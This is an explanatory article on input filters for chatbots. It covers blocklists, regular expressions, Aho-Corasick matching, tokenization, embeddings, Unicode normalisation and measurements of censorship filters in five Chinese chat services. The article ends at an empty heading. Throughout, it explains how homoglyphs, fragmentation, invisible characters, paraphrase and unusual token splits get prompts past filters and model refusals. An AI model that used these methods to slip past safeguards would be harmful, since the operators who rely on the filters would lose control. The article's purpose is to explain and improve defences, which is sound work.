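# Input filtering for language models: keyword blocklists, token-based filters and embedding similarity

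## How a filter and a language model read the same prompt

An input filter is a program that determines whether a user's text, the prompt, reaches a language model. Companies that run chatbots use input filters to block requests when the answer could do harm or the topic doesn't belong in the product. Internet forums and online games were using word filters before language models existed, to search posts for swear words and delete them or replace them with asterisks.

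Suppose a school runs a chatbot that helps pupils with homework and must not discuss gambling. The school puts "casino" on a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or concepts to block. The simplest kind of filter compares the characters of each prompt with that list. It is called a string-level filter because a string is a sequence of characters. If a pupil types "Which casino has the best odds?", the pupil gets a polite notice and the language model never receives the question.

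The input filter is usually one safeguard among several. Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests, and an operator can add an output filter, which checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) note in *Broken-Token* that a classifier (a trained model that scores whether a text belongs to a category, such as "harmful") can screen both prompts and responses, so one program can serve as both filters. An input filter can stop a prompt before the model spends any computation on it, but it has only the prompt to judge by. An output filter can judge the answer itself, although by then the operator has paid to generate it. When the model refuses a request, it can draw on any understanding it would have used to answer. An input filter may lack that understanding because it may work from a quite different representation of the text.

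### Characters and bytes

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, and the UTF-8 encoding, which nearly all web pages use, turns that number into one to four bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, and programmers usually write it as two hexadecimal (base-16) digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then A to F. The Latin letter "a" has the number 97 and takes one byte, written 61 in hexadecimal. The word "casino" is 63 61 73 69 6E 6F.

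The Russian letter а looks the same as the Latin a in most fonts, but Unicode treats it as a separate character with the number 1072. Its entry on the reference site codepoints.net, *U+0430 Cyrillic Small Letter A*, gives its UTF-8 form as two bytes, D0 B0. It needs two bytes because 1072 in binary is 10000110000, and those eleven digits don't fit in one byte. UTF-8 puts the first five digits after the marker 110 and the last six after the marker 10, which gives 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0 in hexadecimal.

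Replacing the Latin a in the banned word "casino" with a Cyrillic а changes its bytes to 63 D0 B0 73 69 6E 6F. The word looks the same to a pupil, but a filter that searches for the original six bytes finds no match. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, calls such pairs confusable and gives "paypal" with a Cyrillic а as an example. It also publishes a table of look-alikes that a filter can use for normalisation, which means rewriting text into a standard form before comparing it.

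### Tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, numbered pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, and the language model receives the numbers instead of the characters. Most current models use a method called byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes, the method starts by splitting a large body of text into single bytes, then merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often into a new token. It repeats the count and the merge many thousands of times. To cut up a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

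The procedure is short enough to do by hand on a training text of ten words: "casino" four times, "case" three times, and "cat", "rhino" and "in" once each. The pair "ca" occurs eight times, more often than any other pair, so the procedure merges it first.

| Merge | Pair | Times it occurs | New token | "casino" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c + a | 8 | ca | ca · s · i · n · o |
| 2 | ca + s | 7 | cas | cas · i · n · o |
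| 3 | i + n | 6 | in | cas · in · o |
| 4 | in + o | 5 | ino | cas · ino |
| 5 | cas + ino | 4 | casino | casino |

After five merges the banned word is a single token. Real tokenizers use many more merges. The four that Zychlinski and Kainan examined have vocabularies of roughly 128,000 to 262,000 tokens.

The same table splits the version with the Cyrillic letter into five tokens instead of one: c · D0 · B0 · s · ino. Merge 1 requires a Latin a, which this version lacks, so "ca" never forms, and neither do "cas" and "casino". Merges 3 and 4 still apply and form "ino". A real tokenizer, whose training text includes Russian, would probably have a single token for the two Cyrillic bytes, but the word would still be split into several tokens.

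The merge table also allows splits that the tokenizer never produces. With the tokens above, "casino" can be split in ten ways, including cas · ino, ca · s · in · o and six single letters, but byte-pair encoding always picks the same one. The training data therefore contains common words almost exclusively in their standard split, and one might expect a model to process other splits of the same words poorly.

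### Embeddings

An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a text, and texts with similar content have vectors that lie close together. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains how software produces an embedding. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and a neural network turns each token into a vector that also reflects the tokens around it. Pooling then combines these vectors into one, most simply by averaging them. EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google, works this way. Its 24-layer network turns each token into 768 numbers, pooling averages these vectors over all the tokens, and two further linear steps produce the final 768 numbers (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, *EmbeddingGemma*, 2025).

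Training moves the embedding of a search query towards that of a passage that answers it and away from those of other passages. A text's position therefore depends on which texts it belongs with, and not directly on its spelling. In an example from *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), "dog" and "cat" lie closer together than "cat" and "car", although "cat" and "car" differ by only one letter.

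The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the embeddings' vector lengths, so the fraction depends only on their directions. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point the same way.

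Two invented dimensions are enough to see it work. Let "casino" be (4, 1). In the phrase "betting hall", let "betting" be (5, 1) and "hall" (1, 3), which average to (3, 2). In "long division", let "long" be (1, 3) and "division" (1, 5), which average to (1, 4). Then

$$\text{sim}(\text{casino}, \text{betting hall}) = \frac{4 \times 3 + 1 \times 2}{\sqrt{17} \times \sqrt{13}} \approx 0.94$$

$$\text{sim}(\text{casino}, \text{long division}) = \frac{4 \times 1 + 1 \times 4}{\sqrt{17} \times \sqrt{17}} \approx 0.47$$

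A filter that blocks everything at or above 0.8 would stop "betting hall", which shares no word with the blocklist, and let the arithmetic through. But it would also pass a prompt that contains the banned word "casino" alongside "long" and "division", because the three tokens average to (2, 3), whose similarity to "casino" is only 0.74. Real embedding models are less crude, since each token's vector already depends on its neighbours, but a single word still counts for less as the text around it grows.

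### Three kinds of disguise

Paraphrasing, as when a pupil writes "betting hall" for "casino", changes both the spelling and all the tokens. The embedding should change very little, because embedding models are trained to place phrases with similar meanings close together.

Fragmentation can split a word into single letters, as in "c a s i n o", or a longer request into separate sentences, none of which looks objectionable alone. A filter that ignores spaces would still find the spaced word, because its letters stay in order. But the word's tokens change from one to at least six, because byte-pair encoding does not merge across spaces.

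A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. The standard example is "cаsino" with a Cyrillic а. Only one of the six characters has changed and the word looks the same, but it no longer matches the blocklist, and the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces.

These last two also affect embeddings, even though the meaning has not changed, because an embedding model receives its text from a tokenizer, like any other language model, and the tokens are already altered when they reach it. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) tested nine embedding models on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, measuring how well cosine similarity reproduced the human ranking as the text was corrupted. With a tenth of the words deleted, the models kept 87–89% of their original score. With a tenth of the characters replaced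 at random, they kept only 51–63%. At that level of noise, one replaced character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one deleted word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

The comparison makes word deletion look somewhat less harmful than it is, because the character noise affects far more of the sentence. If each character has a one in ten chance of changing, about 41% of five-letter words are altered. Tao and colleagues found that, for the same number of altered tokens, a word edit shifts the embedding about three times as far as a character edit. Still, another of their tests suggests that the tokenizer causes much of the damage from character noise. They gave four networks the same training, including one that reads single characters and so has no longer tokens to break. It kept 70% of its score under the character noise, while the other three kept 49–55%. The researchers did not test paraphrase. Their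 replacements were random characters rather than look-alikes (homoglyphs), but a tokenizer doesn't process the shapes of letters, so there is little reason to expect a homoglyph to do less damage than any other unexpected character.

### What the model can still make out

Disguising a prompt to get it past a filter works only if the language model can still read it. If the model could not make sense of a pupil's disguised question about gambling, its reply would teach the pupil nothing about the subject. A good deal of evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that models are surprisingly good at reading damaged text.

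The cleanest test keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split into tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave three models questions from 20 benchmarks, including school science, arithmetic and common sense, with the text split in ways the tokenizer would never produce. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with every letter as a separate token. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The models with greater general ability kept more of their performance, which suggests that the much larger models behind commercial chatbots would lose less.

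The researchers traced this skill to instruction tuning, the training stage that turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Before that stage, a model given single letters seems to treat them as misspellings and produces misspelt nonsense. Afterwards, the model answers the same input fluently. Chatbots have this skill because they run on instruction-tuned models.

A chatbot user can normally change the characters in a prompt but not how the model splits them into tokens. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such changes in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, while looking for a way to stop cheating in online exams. They inserted an invisible character after every visible one in a set of school mathematics problems, hoping that a model would fail on the copied text. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%,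 but Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and the Llama models mostly failed. With three invisible characters after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems, while Qwen3-30B solved 2.2%.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested clean text with every character made a separate token. Qwen3-32B scored 93.0%, compared with 95.6% under normal tokenization, while Qwen3-0.6B, a model of the same family about a fiftieth of the size, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Operators have good reason to keep an input filter small, because they have to run it on every prompt. If size affects classifiers in the same way, a small filter will fail on broken-up text before the larger model it protects does. Zychlinski and Kainan give another possible reason for the gap between the two, that developers may have trained the filter on different data from the model.

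Models don't read all altered text correctly. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test of unusual token splits in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its performance, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Performance fell comparatively little in English and most in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular models read many homoglyphs (look-alike letters) as the original character, but miss some that people read without effort.

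A model that can read a disguised request may still fail to refuse it. Ghosh and Jyothi cite earlier work by Geh and colleagues, who found that splitting harmful English requests into tokens in carefully chosen ways could get them past a model's trained refusals without changing the text. Zheng and colleagues observed that instruction-tuned models answer in normally tokenized text however oddly the prompt is split. This gives output filters one advantage, since they will often have plain words to check.

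### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can pass a prompt it should have blocked or block one it should have passed, and comparing filters requires counting both kinds of error. Suppose the homework chatbot receives 1,000 prompts in a week. Fifty are about gambling, and the rest are harmless, including a few probability exercises set in a casino.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
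| About gambling | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The filter blocks 40 of the 50 prompts it should block, a detection rate of 80%. It also blocks 19 of the 950 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 2%. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that should have been blocked, here 40 of 59, or 68%. Although the filter blocks only 2% of harmless prompts, almost a third of the prompts it blocks are harmless, and precision would fall further if gambling prompts were rarer.

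Many filters produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator sets the threshold at which the filter starts to block. In the two-dimensional example the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.8. Lowering it to 0.7 would catch the prompt that mixed "casino" with long division, but it would also block more harmless prompts. If the lower setting blocked 46 of the 50 gambling prompts and 57 of the 950 harmless ones, the detection rate would rise to 92%, the false-positive rate would triple to 6%, and precision would drop to 45%. A detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because any filter can reach 100% detection by blocking everything. A plain blocklist has no threshold, so its operator can only add or remove words.

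## Keyword lists: the Scunthorpe problem and five Chinese chat services

The operator of a blocklist also decides what counts as a match. Suppose the school adds "bet" to its list beside "casino". The simplest program splits each prompt at the spaces and compares every piece with the list, usually ignoring capitals. It blocks "Can I bet on horses?" but passes "Where can I place a bet?", because the last piece is "bet?", which isn't on the list.

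Substring matching looks for the letters "bet" anywhere in the prompt, including inside other words. It finds "bet?", "bets" and "betting", but also "alphabet", "between", "diabetes" and "Elizabeth", words that a homework chatbot would almost certainly need to allow.

A word boundary is a position where a letter or digit meets something else, such as a space, a question mark or the end of the text. If the filter requires a boundary on each side of "bet", it blocks "bet?" but allows "alphabet". *Denied words*, a help page for a commercial chatbot builder, describes a filter of this kind. With "crypto" on the list, the filter matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography", so a pupil can still ask about codes and ciphers. However, the filter also allows "bets" and "betting" unless the school lists them separately.

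A regular expression is a pattern that stands for a set of strings. The pattern `\bbet(s|ting)?\b` matches only "bet", "bets" and "betting". The `\b` marks a word boundary, the bar separates alternatives, and the question mark makes the bracketed part optional. Patterns can also allow for odd spellings. An example in Microsoft's documentation accepts i or 1 as the second character, a or @ as the third, and s or $ as the fourth, which covers eight spellings of "bias". These include the ordinary spelling, so the pattern would also block a statistics pupil's question about bias in a survey. Looser matching tends to block more harmless text. In 2008 the filter on a free wireless network in Whakatāne, New Zealand, compared words by their sound and blocked searches for the town's name, because its first syllable, pronounced the Māori way, resembles an English swear word.

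Finally, a filter can require a combination of keywords and block a prompt only if it contains all of them. The table applies each rule to four prompts, two about gambling and two harmless. The combination rule in the last row requires a form of "bet" together with "place", "site" or "odds".

| Rule | "Where can I place a bet?" | "Which betting site is best?" | "Put these in alphabetical order" | "I bet seven is a prime number" |
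|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word, cut at spaces | passes | passes | passes | blocks |
| Substring | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Word boundary | blocks | passes | passes | blocks |
| Regular expression | blocks | blocks | passes | blocks |
| Combination | blocks | blocks | passes | passes |

The combination rule gets all four right, partly because I chose the words to suit the prompts.

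 It would still block "I bet the decimal place is wrong" and pass "How do I bet on a horse?"

### Thousands of words in one pass

A program that tries each of 10,000 blocklist entries at each position of a 2,000-character prompt makes at least 20 million comparisons. Filters avoid this with a method that Aho and Corasick devised at Bell Laboratories to speed up a library's catalogue search. *Efficient String Matching* (1975) explains the method with the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers".

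Before any text arrives, the program merges the keywords into a tree in which words with the same beginning share a branch. "He", "hers" and "his" all start down the branch h, and "she" has a branch of its own. The program then gives every point in the tree a fallback link. The link leads to the longest ending of the letters so far that is also the beginning of a keyword. From "she", for example, it leads to "he". The search reads the text once, letter by letter. This is what happens with "ushers":

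| Letter read | Place in the tree afterwards | Keywords found |
|---|---|---|
| u | start | none |
| s | s | none |
| h | sh | none |
| e | she | she, he |
| r | her | none |
| s | hers | hers |

When the program reaches the r after "she", it follows the fallback link from "she" to "he", because no keyword begins with "sher". From "he", the r leads to "her", so the program never has to reread a letter.

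Each letter takes the program at most one step deeper into the tree, and each fallback brings it at least one step back up. The program can't climb further than it has descended, so there are always fewer fallbacks than letters, and a text of *n* letters needs fewer than 2*n* moves. "Ushers" needs seven, six for the letters and one for the fallback. A 2,000-character prompt needs fewer than 4,000, whether the list has ten entries or 10,000. A longer list uses more memory and makes the tree slower to build, but the program builds it only when the list changes. In the library, the new search took a fifth to a tenth as long as the old one.

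The method finds substrings, so to match whole words a filter must also check the characters on either side of each hit. The guarantee doesn't extend to all regular expressions, and some software can take extremely long to process a badly written pattern. Ordinary patterns are fast, though, and a keyword list adds negligible time compared with running the model. *CYGNET* (2026) measured a median of 0.052 milliseconds for the regular-expression step of a checker for database queries, while a language model typically takes one to several seconds to respond. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), which tested ways to stop pupils from overriding a tutoring chatbot's instructions, the regular-expression checks also took less than a millisecond.

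### Scunthorpe

When the American internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, its sign-up program rejected residents of Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, because the second to fifth letters of the name spell an obscenity. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told one resident that, for AOL's purposes, the town was now called "Sconthorpe". An AOL spokeswoman confirmed the renaming to the local newspaper and said the company was working on a fix. False positives of this kind have been called the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

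Readers of The Risks Digest (1996), a forum about computer failures, pointed out that the new spelling contained a French vulgarity with the same meaning as the English one. Another reader joked that AOL would have to change its own name, because the "am" in "America" means the same in Turkish. The shorter a blocklist entry is and the more languages users write in, the more innocent words will contain it.

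Matching on word boundaries fixes this. It would also have helped in May 2020, when Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept the surname of Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, off the list of trending topics even though he dominated the news for days. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a *Guardian* report that several misspellings of the name, which the filter missed, trended instead.

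Some operators keep substring matching and add a list of exceptions. This fixes "Scunthorpe" once somebody has complained, but Penistone and Clitheroe each need their own exception. The problem has persisted for decades since AOL's sign-up program. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium gave automatic content filters as a main reason for renaming one of its fictional gods, whose old name contained a racial slur.

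Matching on word boundaries doesn't help when a word has both a banned use and an ordinary one. In late 1995 AOL banned the word "breast", then relented after several days of online protests by breast cancer patients, as the ACLU's *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995) recounts. The homework chatbot has the same problem with a probability exercise set in a casino.

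The problem also appeared in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that uses a language model to suggest program code. According to NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and his colleagues found that the product had a built-in list of 1,170 words, which blocked both users' input and the assistant's suggestions. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries had more to do with avoiding embarrassment than with protecting users.

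Copilot stored the list as hashes, which are codes from which the original words are hard to recover. A filter can hash each word of the input and look for the result on its list. The hash of a long word doesn't resemble the hashes of shorter words inside it, so this design lends itself to whole-word matching and would probably have avoided the Scunthorpe problem. Users still complained in a GitHub forum thread, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, that the assistant stopped making suggestions in code that contained "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where software has to record such things. These reports aren't a controlled test, but they match what one would expect from a list that contains ordinary words.

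Word boundaries also cause misses. German writes "Spielcasino" as a single word, so a filter that looks for "casino" with a boundary on each side won't find it. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a filter has to match substrings or first work out where the words are. Matching substrings can block unrelated text when the blocked word is a single character. In July 2011, amid rumours that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, Chinese web searches for his surname returned only a legal notice. The character also means "river", so searches for the Yangtze returned the same notice.

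### Five Chinese chat services

Chinese companies have more experience with keyword lists than most. The law makes them liable for forbidden content on their services, but the government rarely tells them which words to block. Batke and Edelson report in *Service-Level Censorship* that companies write their own lists, which differ between companies and change over time. Some entries apply only in combination. A worker who reviewed content for a search engine said that "concentration camp" isn't sensitive alone, but becomes so with "Xinjiang", the region in north-western China.

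Chatbots also use these methods. The most detailed measurements come from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions on potentially sensitive subjects and put each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they sent every query five times to each of five services (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen), for a total of 6,000 tests. A program typed the questions into each service's ordinary web page and opened a new chat each time so that earlier questions couldn't affect the result.

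A user who receives a refusal often can't tell whether it came from an input filter, an output filter or the model, so the researchers decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the servers. Qwen's error messages are labelled with the stage, input or output. DeepSeek and Kimi also send explicit errors, and the timing of those errors shows whether a search or an answer had already begun. Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no such errors, so the researchers inferred the stage from other signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a change of subject when no answer had appeared.

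The services differed enormously in how much they blocked. This table counts the queries that each service blocked at least once in five attempts, at any stage:

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) |
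| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) |

These totals include blocks on search results and answers, so they can't be used to rank the input filters. About 79% of Baidu-Chat's blocks came at the output stage, while 74% of Qwen's and 89% of Doubao's came at the input stage. The totals also don't show which filter works best. Nobody outside the companies knows which questions each one meant to block, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate, and they can't estimate a false-positive rate because the set contained no everyday prompts. Doubao's low total could mean that its list is short or poor, or that its model avoids the subjects without a filter.

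When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage, it did so in all five attempts. Qwen blocked 33 queries this way. Baidu-Chat was the exception, with only one input block. It usually began the search process first and stopped some queries before any results came back. This happened 38 times across ten queries.

Output filters behaved quite differently. Of the 349 queries they blocked, only 29 were blocked in all five attempts. The filters themselves may still be consistent, because a language model words its answer differently each time, and a banned name may appear in one version but not the next. An input filter receives the same characters whenever someone repeats a question. Ablove and colleagues found that output blocking was most consistent where the answer could hardly avoid the sensitive words, as when DeepSeek had to say who leads China.

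Regularity alone doesn't prove that a filter uses a keyword list, since a trained classifier can also give the same text the same score every time. For better evidence, the researchers looked for the part of each query that caused the block. Every query blocked at the input stage, or by Baidu-Chat before its search, contained at least one keyword or combination of keywords that triggered the filter on its own, regardless of what the user wanted to know about the subject. Respelling got every one of these queries past the filters. A classifier could fail in that way too, but together the results fit the researchers' conclusion that the services still rely on traditional keyword blocking.

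Faithfully translating a question could also change whether it was blocked, even though its meaning stayed the same. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but when the researchers asked those two in Chinese, it answered each in full more often than not. The company may deliberately apply different rules to foreign readers, or different people may have written the lists.

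A list can cover a paraphrase once the list's author knows about it. Four services blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese. The date is a well-known stand-in for 4 June 1989, the day of the Tiananmen Square massacre, counting on from 31 May. Someone had evidently noticed the expression and added it. The school would likewise have to add "betting hall" after a pupil used it, and then each new term the pupils thought of. Look-alike letters are harder to list, because with only three substitutes for each letter, "casino" has 4,096 spellings.

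The study also found that input filters of any kind can prevent leaks that output filters allow, because they block a prompt before the model writes an answer. All five services sent part or all of an answer to the user's computer before an output filter blocked it. In DeepSeek and Qwen, the interrupted answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, and the text was in the network traffic even though the page hid it.

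### What keyword lists are good for

Large cloud providers still offer keyword lists, generally alongside trained classifiers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes a word filter in Bedrock Guardrails, its safeguards for language models. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes an exact-match filter for prompts and answers. Customers can add up to 10,000 entries of up to three words each and use a profanity list that AWS keeps up to date. AWS suggests blocking the names of competitors or products, among other uses. Customers need a different part of the service to catch misspellings. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced content filters that handle typographical errors and support up to 60 languages.

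In its documentation for Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft similarly describes the default classifiers as sufficient for most needs and recommends blocklists for terms specific to a customer. Blocklists can contain up to 10,000 terms in total.

For that narrower job, a list's greatest strength is probably its predictability. If the school adds "roulette", the change can only affect prompts that contain "roulette", and the school can search last term's prompts to see exactly which ones the new entry would have blocked. Retraining a classifier can change how it classifies any prompt, including ones unrelated to the new examples. AWS also lets customers set an entry to report matches without blocking them, so the school could count how many matches are probability exercises before deciding whether to block the word.

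A person can also look up the reason for every block. Microsoft's service returns the name of the list and the entry that matched, so a teacher who receives a complaint can see at once that "casino" triggered the block. This helps only people with access to the list. Copilot's users had to guess why their suggestions had stopped, and outsiders learned what was on its list only because researchers investigated.

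Keyword blocklists are quick to correct. An edit to a Microsoft blocklist usually takes effect within five minutes and requires no training examples or new model. If a betting company starts advertising to pupils on a Monday morning, the school can block its name before lunch. But hasty edits can also block harmless things. In February 2018 Google hastily changed its shopping search to keep out weapons, and the search then blocked glue guns, Guns N' Roses and Burgundy wine, because "Burgundy" contains "gun".

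Keyword lists work best on strings that can't be reworded, such as access keys, the long random passwords that programs use to log in to one another. A company may want to stop its staff from pasting these keys into an outside chatbot. A key has no innocent second meaning and is too long to appear inside another word by chance, and an employee who pastes one by accident has no reason to disguise it. The company can store the keys as hashes, as Copilot did with its banned words, so that the blocklist doesn't become a readable file of secrets. Embedding similarity would work poorly here because random strings have no meaning to compare.

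A keyword list can also save money when a more expensive filter runs after it. Microsoft's customers can choose to end the analysis as soon as an entry matches, and the service then returns its answer without the classifiers' results. Prompts that don't match, including disguised or reworded ones, still need the classifier.

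## Unicode normalisation as a repair for homoglyphs

Listing every look-alike spelling of a word soon becomes impractical. If each letter has five possible forms, the usual one and four homoglyphs, "casino" has $5^6 = 15{,}625$ spellings, too many for the 10,000-entry blocklists of Amazon and Microsoft. "Roulette", with eight letters, has 390,625. Unicode also contains invisible characters, and a writer can put any number of them between two letters, so a complete list would be infinitely long.

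A single regular expression can cover all 15,625 spellings by accepting any of the five forms in each position. But the school would need such a pattern for every word on its list, and would have to edit every pattern containing "a" whenever somebody found a new look-alike for that letter. Normalisation keeps the look-alikes in a single table and applies it to the prompt. Every spelling the table covers turns back into "casino", so the blocklist needs only one entry for the word.

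### From a disguised word to a plain one

Take a "casino" with a full-width c, a Cyrillic а and an invisible character after the s. (Full-width letters come from East Asian typesetting, where a Latin letter may take up as much room as a Chinese character.) Three steps restore it:

| Step | Characters afterwards |
|---|---|
| None, as typed | full-width c · Cyrillic а · s · invisible character · i · n · o |
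| Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) | c · Cyrillic а · s · invisible character · i · n · o |
| Removal of invisible characters | c · Cyrillic а · s · i · n · o |
| Skeleton mapping | c · a · s · i · n · o |

NFKC is one of four standard forms that the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines. They rest on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences are different ways of storing the same character and should always look the same. Ç, for example, can be one character or a C followed by a separate cedilla. Compatibility equivalence is looser and includes variants that may look different, such as full-width letters, superscripts, circled digits and the bold letters of mathematics. The four forms differ in whether they replace these variants and whether they store an accented letter whole or in parts:

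| Form | Compatibility variants | Accented letters | "Ç²" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | kept | in parts | C, cedilla, ² |
| NFC | kept | whole | Ç, ² |
| NFKD | replaced | in parts | C, cedilla, 2 |
| NFKC | replaced | whole | Ç, 2 |

NFKC normalisation breaks each character down as far as the Unicode tables allow, puts accents into a fixed order, then recombines letters with their accents. It leaves unaccented English text unchanged.

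NFKC leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged because Unicode's tables record which characters are versions of the same letter. A full-width c is a version of the Latin c, but the Cyrillic а belongs to another alphabet and only looks like the Latin a. Other Cyrillic lookalikes even stand for different sounds: с is pronounced "s" and р is pronounced "r". If NFKC merged letters by shape, it would replace many of the Cyrillic letters in Russian text with Latin ones.

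NFKC also does not remove the zero-width space, an invisible character that marks where a line may break, so a filter has to delete such characters separately. Unicode gives most of them a property called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, so a program can find those without its own list.

Replacing look-alikes from other alphabets requires the table in Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). The table gives each confusable character a prototype, the character or characters that represent everything of that shape. The line `0441 ; 0063` maps the Cyrillic с to the Latin c, and another maps œ to the two letters "oe". Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. To compute a string's skeleton, a program converts the string to NFD, deletes the ignorable characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype and applies NFD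 again. For right-to-left scripts, it first puts the characters in display order.

Converting ordinary English to a skeleton can make it harder to read. The digit 1 and the capital I both become a small l, so "In 1492" turns into "ln l492" and "CASINO" into "CASlNO". A filter should therefore compute skeletons for both the blocklist and the prompt, and compare those. It also has to allow for capitals, for example by changing them to lower case before computing the skeletons. The Consortium intends skeletons only for internal comparison and warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers".

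The order of the steps can also matter. The table covers about 6,565 characters, and NFKC gives a different result for 31 of them, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One is the long s (ſ) found in old books, which NFKC converts to s but the skeleton table converts to f because the two look alike. "Caſino" becomes "casino" if NFKC is applied first and "cafino" if the table is applied first.

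### Tests on detectors of AI-written text

Much of the recent evidence on normalisation comes from tests of programs that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested one built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often train as a classifier. It detected all the machine-written samples when they were unaltered. Replacing 5% of the characters with homoglyphs, about 15 per text, reduced the detection rate to 87%. Replacing 20% reduced it to 59%, and replacing 30% made no further difference.

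NFKC didn't help, and 41% of the samples still escaped detection. Mapping common look-alikes to Latin letters instead reduced this to 2%. The detector's original 100% detection rate is weak evidence of its accuracy, because at its default threshold it also labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two repairs, which used the same detector.

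Cleaning a text before the check helps a great deal, but Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that cleaning the training data as well can delete the examples from which a detector learns to cope with disguise. They trained a larger classifier on 1.55 million English texts, including many from RAID, a public benchmark that contains each article in its original form and in eleven altered versions. Normalisation completely undoes three of the alterations: homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and extra spaces. Those altered copies become identical to the originals, so the routine removal of duplicates deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%.

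The researchers then trained the detector on each kind of data and tested it with and without normalisation on RAID's 672,000 hidden test texts. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human writing.

| Training data | Texts under test | Detection rate, unaltered texts | Detection rate, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 95.28% | 79.48% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 95.44% | 94.52% |
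| Raw | Raw | 97.17% | 93.78% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.98% | 96.57% |

The differences are far larger for homoglyphs alone. After training on normalised data, the detector caught only 11.05% of the raw texts that contained them. Training on raw data raised this to 85.78%, and normalising the test texts as well raised it to 96.98%, the same rate as for unaltered text. For zero-width spaces, the three figures were 1.12%, 73.80% and 96.98%. Normalising the test texts lowered detection in nine of the twelve categories, but only by 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points.

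The case for raw training data is weaker if the operator already normalises incoming text. In that case the gain was only about two points, from 94.52% to 96.57%, and each figure comes from a single training run. When Mady and colleagues trained one configuration three times with different random starting values, the results varied by 10.68 points. A version of the detector with extra hand-built features did gain seven points. The jump from 11% to 86% on raw homoglyphs, however, is much too large to be chance.

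### How large should the table be?

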